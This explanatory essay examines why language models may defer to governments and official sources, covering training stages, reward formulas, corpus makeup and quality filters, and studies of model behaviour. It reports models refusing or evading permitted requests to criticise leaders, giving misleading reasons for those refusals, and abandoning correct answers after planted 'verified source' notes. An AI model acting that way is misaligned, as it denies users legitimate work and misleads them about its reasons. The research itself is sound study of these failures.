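# Why language models may favour official positions: training text, human raters and reward models

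## What is deference to authority in a language model, and where in training could it arise?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on huge collections of writing, then on example answers and ratings until they work as assistants. People ask them about many things, including events of which a government has its own version. An official position is whatever a government or public body states as fact or policy. A model defers to authority when it gives a claim or position more weight because an official or institutional body holds it, beyond what that body's accuracy warrants.

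Estimates differ, for example, on how many people died when Iran's government put down nationwide protests in January 2026. The government's figure was 3,117, of whom it counted 2,427 as civilians and security forces and called the rest "terrorists". The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group that verifies each death through activists inside Iran, had counted at least 6,126 by 27 January. According to an Associated Press report carried by TRT World, *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026), the AP could not assess the toll itself because the authorities had cut off the internet. The AP also reported that HRANA's counts had been accurate in earlier unrest and that Iran had undercounted deaths before.

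A deferring answer gives 3,117 as the death toll and either omits the higher count or describes it as an allegation by activists. A weighing answer gives both numbers, explains who counted and how, and concludes that the true figure is probably well above 3,117, though nobody outside can say by how much. An evading answer gives no number, only a statement that the subject is sensitive and accounts differ, and a recommendation to consult trusted sources.

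A model that weighs sources should not simply take the highest figure. Jamshidi, in *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?*, traces the claim of 30,000 to 40,000 dead mainly to a diaspora news outlet and a doctor in Germany, and finds no meaningful corroboration for it nearly six months later. The claim also had official backing from the United States, where Donald Trump spoke of 32,000 dead and later of 42,000. A model would probably give too low a number if it deferred to Tehran, and an unsubstantiated one if it deferred to Washington.

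### What the term leaves out

A model defers to authority when it trusts an official body more than the body's track record justifies, because of its official status. Suppose a state statistics office has been right nine times in ten on a certain kind of question. A model that puts 90% confidence in the office's next figure is using the track record. If it puts 99% confidence in the figure because the office belongs to the state, the extra nine points are deference. Real institutions seldom have a known hit rate, so this gap is much harder to measure than to define. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks for confidence that follows the evidence even where this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies". It also classes deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. Anthropic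 concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these aims.

Evasion is easy to mistake for deference, because both leave the official account unchallenged. One way to tell them apart is to look at how the model handles risky subjects that don't involve a government. A model that avoids risk will also be vague about a scandal in an opposition party or a dispute between two private companies, where there is no official account to defer to.

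Deference to authority also differs from sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user. For example, a model may agree with a user who insists that 40,000 people died, even if no institution supports the claim. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether the two behaviours occur separately. They gave eight models trivia questions with a wrong answer credited either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. In seven of the eight models, the source note flipped 45–88% of the answers that the model had got right without it, and in most models it had a larger effect than the user's claim.

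They then took models whose internals are public, found the pattern of activity that went with each kind of note, and removed it. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by about 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by about 11 points and with a wrong user by about 42. Two other models behaved similarly, but in a fourth, OLMo-2, the researchers could not separate the source effect from a change in the model's general assistant manner. So training a model to stand up to its users does not by itself train it to stand up to its sources. The "verified source" in these prompts was not a government body, so the evidence on governments comes from other work. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), for example, found that models prefer a government's claim to a newspaper's and a newspaper's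 to a private person's.

Deference to official positions is easily confused with obedience to the company that makes or deploys the model, because developers also use the word "authority" for the latter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by level of authority, with OpenAI's own firm rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's, then soft defaults. Quoted text and the results of tools such as web search have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. The ranking covers which instructions the model should follow, but not which sources it should believe. A health ministry's web page found in a search therefore has no authority to instruct the model by default, but the model may still repeat every number on it without checking.

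Conversely, if a developer orders a model never to contradict a government and the model complies, that is obedience rather than deference, even though the user sees the same text in either case. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so a developer who wants such answers must, at least in principle, ask for them explicitly.

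### The stages of training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe for turning raw models into assistants that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers have since added a good deal to it, but deference could enter at any of its stages.

Pretraining is the first stage and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus, an enormous collection of text taken largely from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Deference could arise at this stage if official bodies and government-controlled outlets write much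 of the corpus and censors remove the replies, because the official version then becomes the most likely continuation. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media, meaning news outlets that a state owns, funds or runs, make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, Russian-language web text on some topics leans towards a single state-endorsed view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives.

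All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it starts with example answers. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but each text is now a question followed by a good answer. The early recipe used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. If the examples often cite a ministry or a health agency as the final authority, the model can learn to do the same as part of what an answer looks like. It can also pick up the habits of whichever model wrote the examples.

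Next, the developer collects preference data. A rater, who is a person paid to compare answers, looks at two or more candidate answers to each question and marks which is better, usually with written guidelines. Increasingly, another model does the comparing. This stage has two proposed sources of deference. The guidelines may equate "official" with "reliable", and a rater who is unsure of the facts may pick the answer least likely to cause trouble.

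The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores the quality of any answer with a single number. A reward model may turn a weak, inconsistent preference among raters into a general rule, for instance by giving lower scores to answers that take a side. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this, since it finds that the standard process magnifies small quirks in preference data.

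In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This may amplify any lean already in the scores, though it adds no new information about governments.

Current training methods repeat these steps over many rounds. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the recorded choices. A growing share of post-training rewards solutions to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, where official positions rarely come up. Many finished assistants also search the web while they answer, so official text can also influence their answers after training has ended.

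### How text and ratings combine

Two formulas describe the later stages. The first is the Bradley-Terry rule, which links scores to choices. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) calls it the most common model for learning from preferences:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of 1 for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the chance.

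In training, the developer looks for the scores that, under this rule, make the recorded choices most probable. If raters pick the official framing of an event over a critical one in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. When the record contains only choices, the scores move in the same direction whether a rater picks the official version because it is accurate, because a ministry issued it or to stay out of trouble.

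The second formula gives the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. In the notation of Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, slightly adapted, it reads:

P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the question and y is a possible answer. P_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives that answer, and P_tuned(y | x) is the probability after tuning. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and β (beta) sets how much the score counts. Z(x) is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The "base" model is usually the one that reinforcement learning starts from, which has already been trained on example answers.

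The formula follows from training to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers want the penalty because a reward model is only a stand-in for good judgement, and a system trained to maximise its scores without restraint goes wrong in odd ways. Christian and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 1/β, so a larger β gives the scores more influence, whereas Lambert gives it a weight of β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers another way to see why the two parts multiply, treating the starting model as a prior belief and the exponential of the reward as evidence.

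Suppose a base model gives the official framing of an event a probability of 0.6 and the critical framing 0.4, with no other answers possible. The reward model scores the official framing 1 point higher, and β is 1. The official framing then has a weight of 0.6 × 2.718, or about 1.63, and the critical framing has a weight of 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. Dividing 1.63 by the total of 2.03 gives the official framing a new probability of about 0.80. The training text alone would have left it at 0.60, and the ratings alone, applied to a base model that gave both framings equal probability, would have raised it to 0.73.

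| Base probability of official framing | Reward advantage of official framing | β | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 1 | 0.36 |

A reward advantage of 0.4 corresponds to raters who prefer the official framing only 60% of the time. Combined with an equally mild lean in the text, it raises the probability of the official framing to 0.69, or to 0.92 if the developer gives the scores five times as much weight. Ratings that favour the critical framing can also undo a lean in the text, as the last row shows. But if censorship has left the critical framing with a base probability of 0.01, raters would have to prefer it 99 times in 100 to make the two framings equally likely at β = 1.

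Real training only approximates the formula, and the two factors are probably not independent, because developers build reward models out of language models. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models on two different base models with identical preference data, each kept some of its base model's leanings. Their main test concerned words for achievement and for relationships, so it shows how a lean towards governments could carry over, but not that it does. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that most of the ten reward models it examined gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Human raters may have a similar preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour answers that are already likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.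 If so, one lean in the text counts twice, and the 0.69 and 0.92 in the table could arise even if no rater held any view about officials.

The finished model's behaviour is weak evidence of which training stage caused its deference. An assistant that gives the official framing 80% of the time may have given it 60% of the time before training on human ratings, and then been trained with raters who favoured that framing. It may also have given it 80% of the time from the start, and been trained with raters who had no preference.

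## Do language models in fact favour official sources and protect officials from criticism?

When a government agency and another source contradict each other and nothing else distinguishes them, most language models choose the government agency's version. *Whose Facts Win?* tested this on invented people, buildings and organisations, so that no model could already know the answer. In one example, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth (15 October 1986 or 14 August 1987), and the model has to pick a date. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs and gave them to 13 assistants from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families that anyone can download and run. They also invented the sources, each of which was a public body such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a local newspaper, a named private person or a social media account.

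### How far a source's name moves an answer

A model may lean towards one date before it sees any source, for instance because that date comes first. The researchers' measure subtracts this lean:

preference for source X over source Y = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Source X backs answer A, source Y backs the other answer, and P(A | …) is the probability that the model assigns to A in each condition. Suppose a model assigns the 1986 date a probability of 0.55 when the tables carry no labels, and 0.70 when the civil registry backs that date and a newspaper backs the other. The preference score is then +0.15, or 15 points in favour of the registry. If the probability had instead dropped to 0.45, the score would be −0.10, or 10 points in favour of the newspaper. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the score over all pairs.

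The models were fairly uniform in ranking government above newspapers and newspapers above individuals. Eleven of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both private persons and social media accounts. The ranking persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, although under one rewording only nine models placed both institutions on top. It also persisted when they added the option "Can't be answered", which was the right choice because the tables don't contain the answer. Most models rarely chose that option. With sources named, its average probability ranged from 0.2% in two of the OLMo-2 models to 56% in one Qwen2.5 model.

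The size of the preference depends heavily on what the government source is compared with. In the smallest Gemma model, a government label moved the answer by about 30 points when the alternative was a table marked as having no source, but by only about 3 points when the alternative was a social media account. For that model, having a source mattered far more than whether the source was official.

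Repetition can overturn the ranking. When two social media accounts gave the same date in separate tables, all 13 models switched to the accounts' date, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was still 30 points when one account's table appeared twice, but only 6 when two accounts shared a single table, and in that case the models still favoured the government's date. So the models were responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of accounts giving the date. An instruction to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. These results concern repetition within one prompt, and repetition across a training corpus may work differently.

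The models evidently give weight to official status, but the experiment can't show that they give it too much. A civil registry is a better source for a date of birth than a stranger's account, and the researchers matched each agency to the kind of question. The agencies were also invented, so they have no record of accuracy to compare with the models' trust in them. The disputed facts were things like heights, budgets and headquarters, which a government seldom has a reason to lie about. The researchers didn't test harder cases, such as a death toll after a crackdown.

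### Giving up a right answer

The trivia test by Kumar and Chopra measures excess trust more directly, because the questions have known answers and a model that switches to the false answer in the "verified source" note has made an error because of the note. Seven of the eight models switched often, with rates of about 45% for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, 65% for GPT-OSS and 88% for Grok-4.20. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, changed 0.6% of its answers. The scoring program could read only about 77% of Gemini's answers, against more than 90% for the other models, but unreadable answers seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

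The wording of the note made a large difference. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged suggestion, 21% after a flat assertion and 66% when the note mentioned a verified source. Placement also mattered in separate tests, where Qwen3.5 followed the wrong answer 85% of the time when it was in an inserted note but 41% when it was in a retrieved document, which is closer to what happens when an assistant searches the web. GPT-OSS followed it 98% and 70% of the time, respectively.

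Sources sway some of these models much more than users do. The verified-source note raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user's claim of expertise raised it by less than 1. In GPT-5.4, the source note raised the rate by 35 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3. We would expect this pattern if developers had trained their models to agree less with users but left their trust in sources alone, but developers publish too little about that training to confirm it. In Qwen3.5, however, the user's claim had 85% of the effect of the source note.

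Inside the models, the patterns of activity for the two kinds of note point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical), even though removing them has different effects. Kumar and Chopra therefore ran a second test that left the prompt unchanged and shifted only the part of the activity that distinguishes a source from a user. Shifting it towards "user" removed 55–61% of the gap between the two kinds of compliance in three models, and shifting it the other way made the models follow users more. This suggests that the small difference between the patterns affects behaviour.

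For two reasons, these results do not measure deference to governments. "Verified" means that somebody has checked the answer, which is a reason to trust it whoever issued it. The flip rate also counts both lucky guesses and answers that a model was sure of. Dropping a guess in favour of a checked source is reasonable, so some unknown share of the flips is not a fault.

### Requests for criticism

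Protecting officials from criticism is a different behaviour, and the main evidence on it comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a group of 20 experts who make binding rulings on what Meta may remove from its platforms. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta doesn't control. One of the ten models in the study is Meta's, but the company had no part in the research.

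The study compared five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The four targets in each country were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. The researchers sent each model seven requests about each target, five times each, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced an answer. They sent the requests in English in March 2026, from an internet address in Australia, with the hosting companies' extra content filters switched off.

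Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive countries and 34% for the restrictive ones. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the rate for China was 45%. The Oversight Board also counted evasive responses, such as a neutral flyer or a limerick with nothing negative in it, as refusals.

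From the raw percentages, the odds of a refusal are about three times as high for restrictive countries (0.34/0.66 divided by 0.14/0.86). The Board estimates that they are 8.6 times as high, using a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, countries and targets (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27). The odds are therefore fairly clearly higher for restrictive countries, but how much higher is uncertain, probably because the comparison covers only ten countries.

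The average also hides large differences between models. These are the rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

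Three of the eight models show no meaningful gap, so protecting repressive leaders is not a general trait of language models. Developers have released newer models since March 2026, and these figures may not apply to them.

When models treated leaders differently, the reasons they gave were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, citing a rule that covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal does not reliably show the cause.

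Three more requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and the models declined these equally often for both groups of countries (41% of the time). When they answered, they were no more likely to say that a restrictive government had done a good job than a permissive one, and they were less likely to say that the user should support it. But they were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to join a protest against it. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually citing human rights, but told users that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi Jinping or Erdoğan. The explanations mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 answers against protest in restrictive countries (57%), compared with 18 of 145 in permissive countries (12%).

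For the most part, these models rated these governments poorly and warned the user off, which is closer to evasion than to deference. A model that had absorbed the governments' view of themselves should have rated them highly. The opinion results depend mainly on the few models that seldom refuse, and the clearest exception is that the two Chinese-developed DeepSeek models answered favourably about China.

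### What might explain the refusals

Some refusals cited local law as the reason. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, when it declined to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. All six developers also tell their users to obey local law. But the requests came from Australia, where flyers criticising those kings are legal, and other results are hard to explain by local law. The models refused to write protest flyers more often than limericks mocking a king, though the limericks are plainer insults. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan that the researchers asked for, even though Turkey enforces laws against criticising the authorities. Taiwan has robust protection for speech, yet it ranked fifth out of ten countries for refusals, above at least one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus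 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive countries.

Company caution accounts for more of this. A developer that worries about harm to protesters, trouble with governments or accusations of bias may train its models to avoid arguing for a side or urging action on sensitive subjects. That would explain why flyers fare worse than limericks, why the models mention risk so often, and perhaps why the results for Taiwan, whose status is a sensitive subject, resemble those for restrictive countries. The caution need not come from government pressure. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, writes as a member of the Board that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. But a general policy of caution should apply equally to all leaders, as it roughly does in GPT-5.2.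 Something else must lead the models with a wide gap to treat some leaders as more dangerous to criticise than others.

The training text could be the cause. English-language writing about the Thai king includes many reports of people jailed for insulting him, whereas writing about Trump includes a lot of satire for a model to imitate. A model could learn from this that criticising the king is dangerous and criticising Trump is routine, even without a rule about either man. The language of a prompt can matter too. Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, cites an example from other research in which ChatGPT answers differently in English and in Chinese when asked whether China is a democracy. But training text can't be the full explanation. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro come from the same company and probably share much of their training text, yet one refused nothing and the other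 refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries.

The model most likely learns to associate a country with danger from its training text, and later training determines whether it acts on that association. The Oversight Board similarly suggests that weak associations from training data might explain some of the differences and that the more consistent behaviours probably come from later training, but it says it can't determine the cause.

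Its choice of countries makes the question harder to settle. The restrictive countries all have enforced insult laws and a "not free" rating from Freedom House, a US organisation that scores political rights, and most of them probably get less satire in English than the US or Britain. Any of these differences could produce the gap. A cleaner experiment would use the method of *Whose Facts Win?* with an invented country. Some prompts would say that the country jails its critics, others would say that it doesn't, and the refusals would be counted for each. If one sentence about the law raised the number of refusals, an association with particular real leaders could not explain the increase.

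Ranking a registry above a newspaper, believing a note marked "verified" and refusing to write a flyer are three different behaviours, and they need not share a cause. They also don't clearly occur together in the same models. Grok-4.20 abandoned 87.5% of its correct answers after seeing a false note marked "verified", but Grok 4 Fast refused no request for critical material. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never followed the false note, but Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Cambodia five times out of five. These comparisons are only suggestive because they involve different versions of each model. None of the three studies identifies the stage of training responsible, and all of them tested finished assistants without comparing them with their base models. *Whose Facts Win?* attributes the ranking to human preferences reflected in training data, but its experiment did not test that assumption.

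## How much of the training text comes from governments and other institutions?

Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their training text, so the available counts come from open corpora. Whether official text is overrepresented in those corpora depends on what its share is compared with, which could be official bodies' share of people, writing, readership or reliable information.

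Institutions write much more of the web than their numbers would suggest. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page about their creator. Their classifier assigned about 7.7 million to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. Many of the organisations are businesses, but individuals' sites are a minority even before anyone filters the text.

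Relative to all the writing on the web, official text is overrepresented in training data only if the developer's selection favours it. Relative to what people read, some official text is heavily overrepresented. For example, Google Patents is the largest single site in one widely used corpus, though few people read patents.

The definition of deference requires the last baseline, reliable information, which nobody has counted. That baseline also changes from question to question. A statistics office may be the only good source for last month's unemployment rate, while an interior ministry may be the worst source on deaths its own police caused.

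### Official text in a web crawl

The best-known count is in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which audited a corpus called C4. C4's makers took the April 2019 data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed whatever did not look like natural English. This left 156 billion of about 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

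The audit describes the text from .gov, the web ending for US government bodies, as "a significant portion" of C4, and .gov is among the 25 largest endings. The US military's ending, .mil, is outside the top 25 and supplies 33.9 million tokens from about 58,000 pages, or 0.02% of C4. Britain's defence ministry and armed forces add 1.2 million tokens.

Google Patents is the largest site in C4, ahead of Wikipedia and the New York Times, and a second patent site is in the top ten. More than a tenth of the patents come from offices that require a language other than English, so much of the text in those patents is probably machine-translated. Patent offices publish patents, but inventors and their lawyers write most of the words, so counting text by publisher overstates how much of it governments wrote.

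C4 also contains much more text from some governments than from others. Servers in the United States host 51.3% of the pages in a sample of C4. India has one of the largest English-speaking populations, but its servers host only 3.4% as many pages as American ones. Hosting is a poor guide to authorship, since many Indian sites use foreign data centres, but the gap is so large that C4 probably does contain far more text from the US government than from the Indian government.

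### Why copyright law favours official writing

Official text makes up a much larger share of corpora built to avoid copyright disputes. Developers have faced a series of lawsuits for training on ordinary web pages, so several groups have collected only text that they believe anyone may reuse. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) explains the rules behind one such corpus. Under section 105 of the US Copyright Act, works that federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright. A court doctrine dating from an 1834 Supreme Court case also keeps statutes, judicial decisions and similar legal texts free of copyright.

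The KL3M team includes a source if it was free of copyright when written, has since entered the public domain, or has a licence that allows commercial training without awkward conditions. Federal websites and regulations meet the first criterion, and patents meet the second. Wikipedia meets none of them, because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, and the team worried that this might apply to a model. The criteria have nothing to do with politics, but they admit the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and exclude Wikipedia.

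A strict legal test favours official writing in general and American official writing in particular. Britain keeps many official works under Crown copyright or behind a licence, whereas the European Union asks only for acknowledgement on much of its material.

Other teams use different criteria for choosing text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) accepts Wikipedia's licence and gathers text from 30 sources. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens in many languages, including text from old books and newspapers. The table adds up the official sources in both. "Other official text" covers laws, court decisions, parliamentary debates, regulations and agency documents, plus financial filings in Common Corpus.

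| Corpus and stage | Patent office text | Other official text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, as collected | 13% | 2% | 16% |
| Common Pile, after filtering | 36% | 7% | 43% |
| Common Pile, main training mix | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Common Pile, final training phase | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Common Corpus | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The same project can therefore truthfully report an official share of 43%, 9% or zero. The share jumps after filtering mainly because the team removed most of the computer code, which had made up the bulk of the collection. It then falls because developers rarely train a model on each source in proportion to its size. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on the larger sources separately and used their scores on standard tests to decide how heavily to weight each source. They trained the main model on only a quarter of the patents and a quarter of the documents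 from the US Government Publishing Office, but repeated the smaller collection of British parliamentary debates six times.

These shares matter less than what other text is in the corpus. Copyright on a newspaper article lasts for decades, so a corpus built to avoid legal risk can include this year's agency statements but little of this year's journalism. In the Common Pile's main training mix, the dedicated news source makes up 0.04% of the tokens, about a hundredth as much as official text other than patents. Common Corpus includes American newspapers only up to 1963, but filings with the US financial regulator up to 2024. Publishers who block crawlers may also shift ordinary web corpora away from journalism and toward official text.

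*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) shows how legal caution can bring official positions directly into the training text. About 11 billion of the dataset's 211 billion tokens (5%) come from the websites of governments other than the US federal government. Text on these sites is often copyrighted, but the team argues that using it is probably fair because governments publish to inform the public and seldom sell what they write. The team's list of permitted web addresses includes the Russian government's main site, as well as those of Canada, Japan and the EU.

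For other websites, the team looked for known permissive licences or words that signal one, and left out pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". It also removed English Wikipedia biographies of living people, to reduce the risk of a model repeating false claims about them. A model could therefore be trained on what a government publishes about its leader but not on that leader's Wikipedia biography. This seems more likely to make the model deferential than patents in the training text, however many there are.

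These high shares of official text are found in a small and unusual class of models, and the findings don't transfer easily to the big commercial ones. Langlais and colleagues compared their corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a popular web corpus, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped, partly because they had collected large sets of PDF files, which ordinary crawls mostly miss. They also note that recent models from several large developers were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, many times more than any openly licensed corpus holds.

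### How quality filters add weight

Raw web text is full of spam, menus and broken code, so nearly every developer filters it. A filter can raise the official share without adding a single official page, simply by removing more of everything else. If official text has share s before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction k of official text and a fraction m of the rest, then:

share after filtering = s × k / (s × k + (1 − s) × m)

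If 2% of a crawl is official text, and a filter keeps 60% of that text but only 20% of everything else, the official share rises to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196), or about 5.8%. The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a filter that removes most of the crawl still leaves the official share unchanged if it keeps the same percentage of official and other text.

Many filters get their idea of quality from examples. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They took 240 million words of "good" text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They set this against 240 million words of random Common Crawl pages and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It counts the words and short phrases on a page and turns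 the counts into a score with the same curve as the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is the count of one word or phrase, each w is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and b is a constant. A phrase common in the good text gets a positive weight, and one common in the random pages gets a negative weight. Two uses of a phrase with a weight of 0.4 would raise a page's score from 0.5 to 0.69. The developer then keeps pages above a cutoff, or keeps high-scoring pages more often than low-scoring ones, without checking at any stage whether they are true.

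The rebuilt classifier sorted unseen text correctly 91.7% of the time. The researchers then used it to score articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which vary in subject and style but come from the same kind of author. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, other things being equal. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and each doubling in length raised the score by 9 points. Articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher.

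A ministry's press release and a newspaper's investigation of that ministry both have most of the traits this filter favours, since both are about politics and seldom contain the word "I". News outlets such as the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post are the largest sites in OpenWebText, and they criticise governments every day. The filter thus favours an institutional style of writing, whichever side the writer is on. It disfavours short, informal posts about the same events, such as one by a protester who saw the police open fire.

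Gururangan and colleagues found that the filters' scores did not correspond to factuality ratings of news sources. This weakens the argument that such filters are justified because institutional writing is more accurate. If a model gives more weight to polished writing because filters let more of it through, accuracy does not justify the extra weight.

Later developers mostly kept the method but changed the examples of good text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes the filter for Google's PaLM model, which again used Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books. The first LLaMA model used pages that Wikipedia cites as references. Wikipedia's editors prefer published, established sources, so this choice probably favours institutions more than most other choices would. The KL3M team measured how far a document departs from the typical features of high-quality legal sources, such as their line lengths and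 share of capital letters, so pages that resemble legal documents score best.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on the websites in their study, including four that select for English rather than quality. The simple rules used for DeepMind's Gopher model, which check things like length, repetition and stray symbols, removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. Sites that mostly list products did badly because they contain few full sentences. The rules removed between 26% and 31% of pages in every region. Assuming an average of 27%, and that government pages fared as well as legal ones, a 2% official share would grow to only 2.2%. This is a guess, since the legal sites are probably mostly law firms, but it suggests that such rules raise the official share only slightly. Classifiers trained on examples could raise it much more, and Lucy and colleagues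 found that some of them act like filters for subject matter.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers ask an existing language model to rate pages against a written definition of quality. If that model already favours official sources, it could rate their pages higher and so increase their share of the next model's training text. A simple test would be to give the rating model the same text twice, once under a ministry's name and once under a blogger's, and compare the ratings.

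A separate set of filters removes harmful content. The one used for C4 dropped any page containing a word from a list of obscenities, which cut the corpus from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. Such a rule can remove an angry post about a minister and keep the minister's own statement. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four harm filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The C4 word list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% for cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged, though the researchers had picked the sample to include many disagreements between systems. None of the four filters targets political speech, so any criticism they remove is lost because of its tone or vocabulary.

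Some developers deliberately remove political subjects from their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how its developers, worried about one-sided Russian text, sorted their Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the documents. The deletion covers both state-approved accounts and any surviving dissent, so the model should end up with less information about these subjects in Russian rather than favouring the opposite view.

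### Officials in the news

Counting web addresses misses official speech that reaches the corpus through journalists. A newspaper article about a crackdown counts as news, even if every figure in it comes from the interior ministry.

For his book *Reporters and Officials* (1973), the political scientist Leon Sigal counted the sources in a sample of front-page stories from the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1949 and 1969. Roughly three-quarters were officials of the American and foreign governments. Much of the information came through routine channels such as press conferences and official releases, which give a reporter usable material before the deadline.

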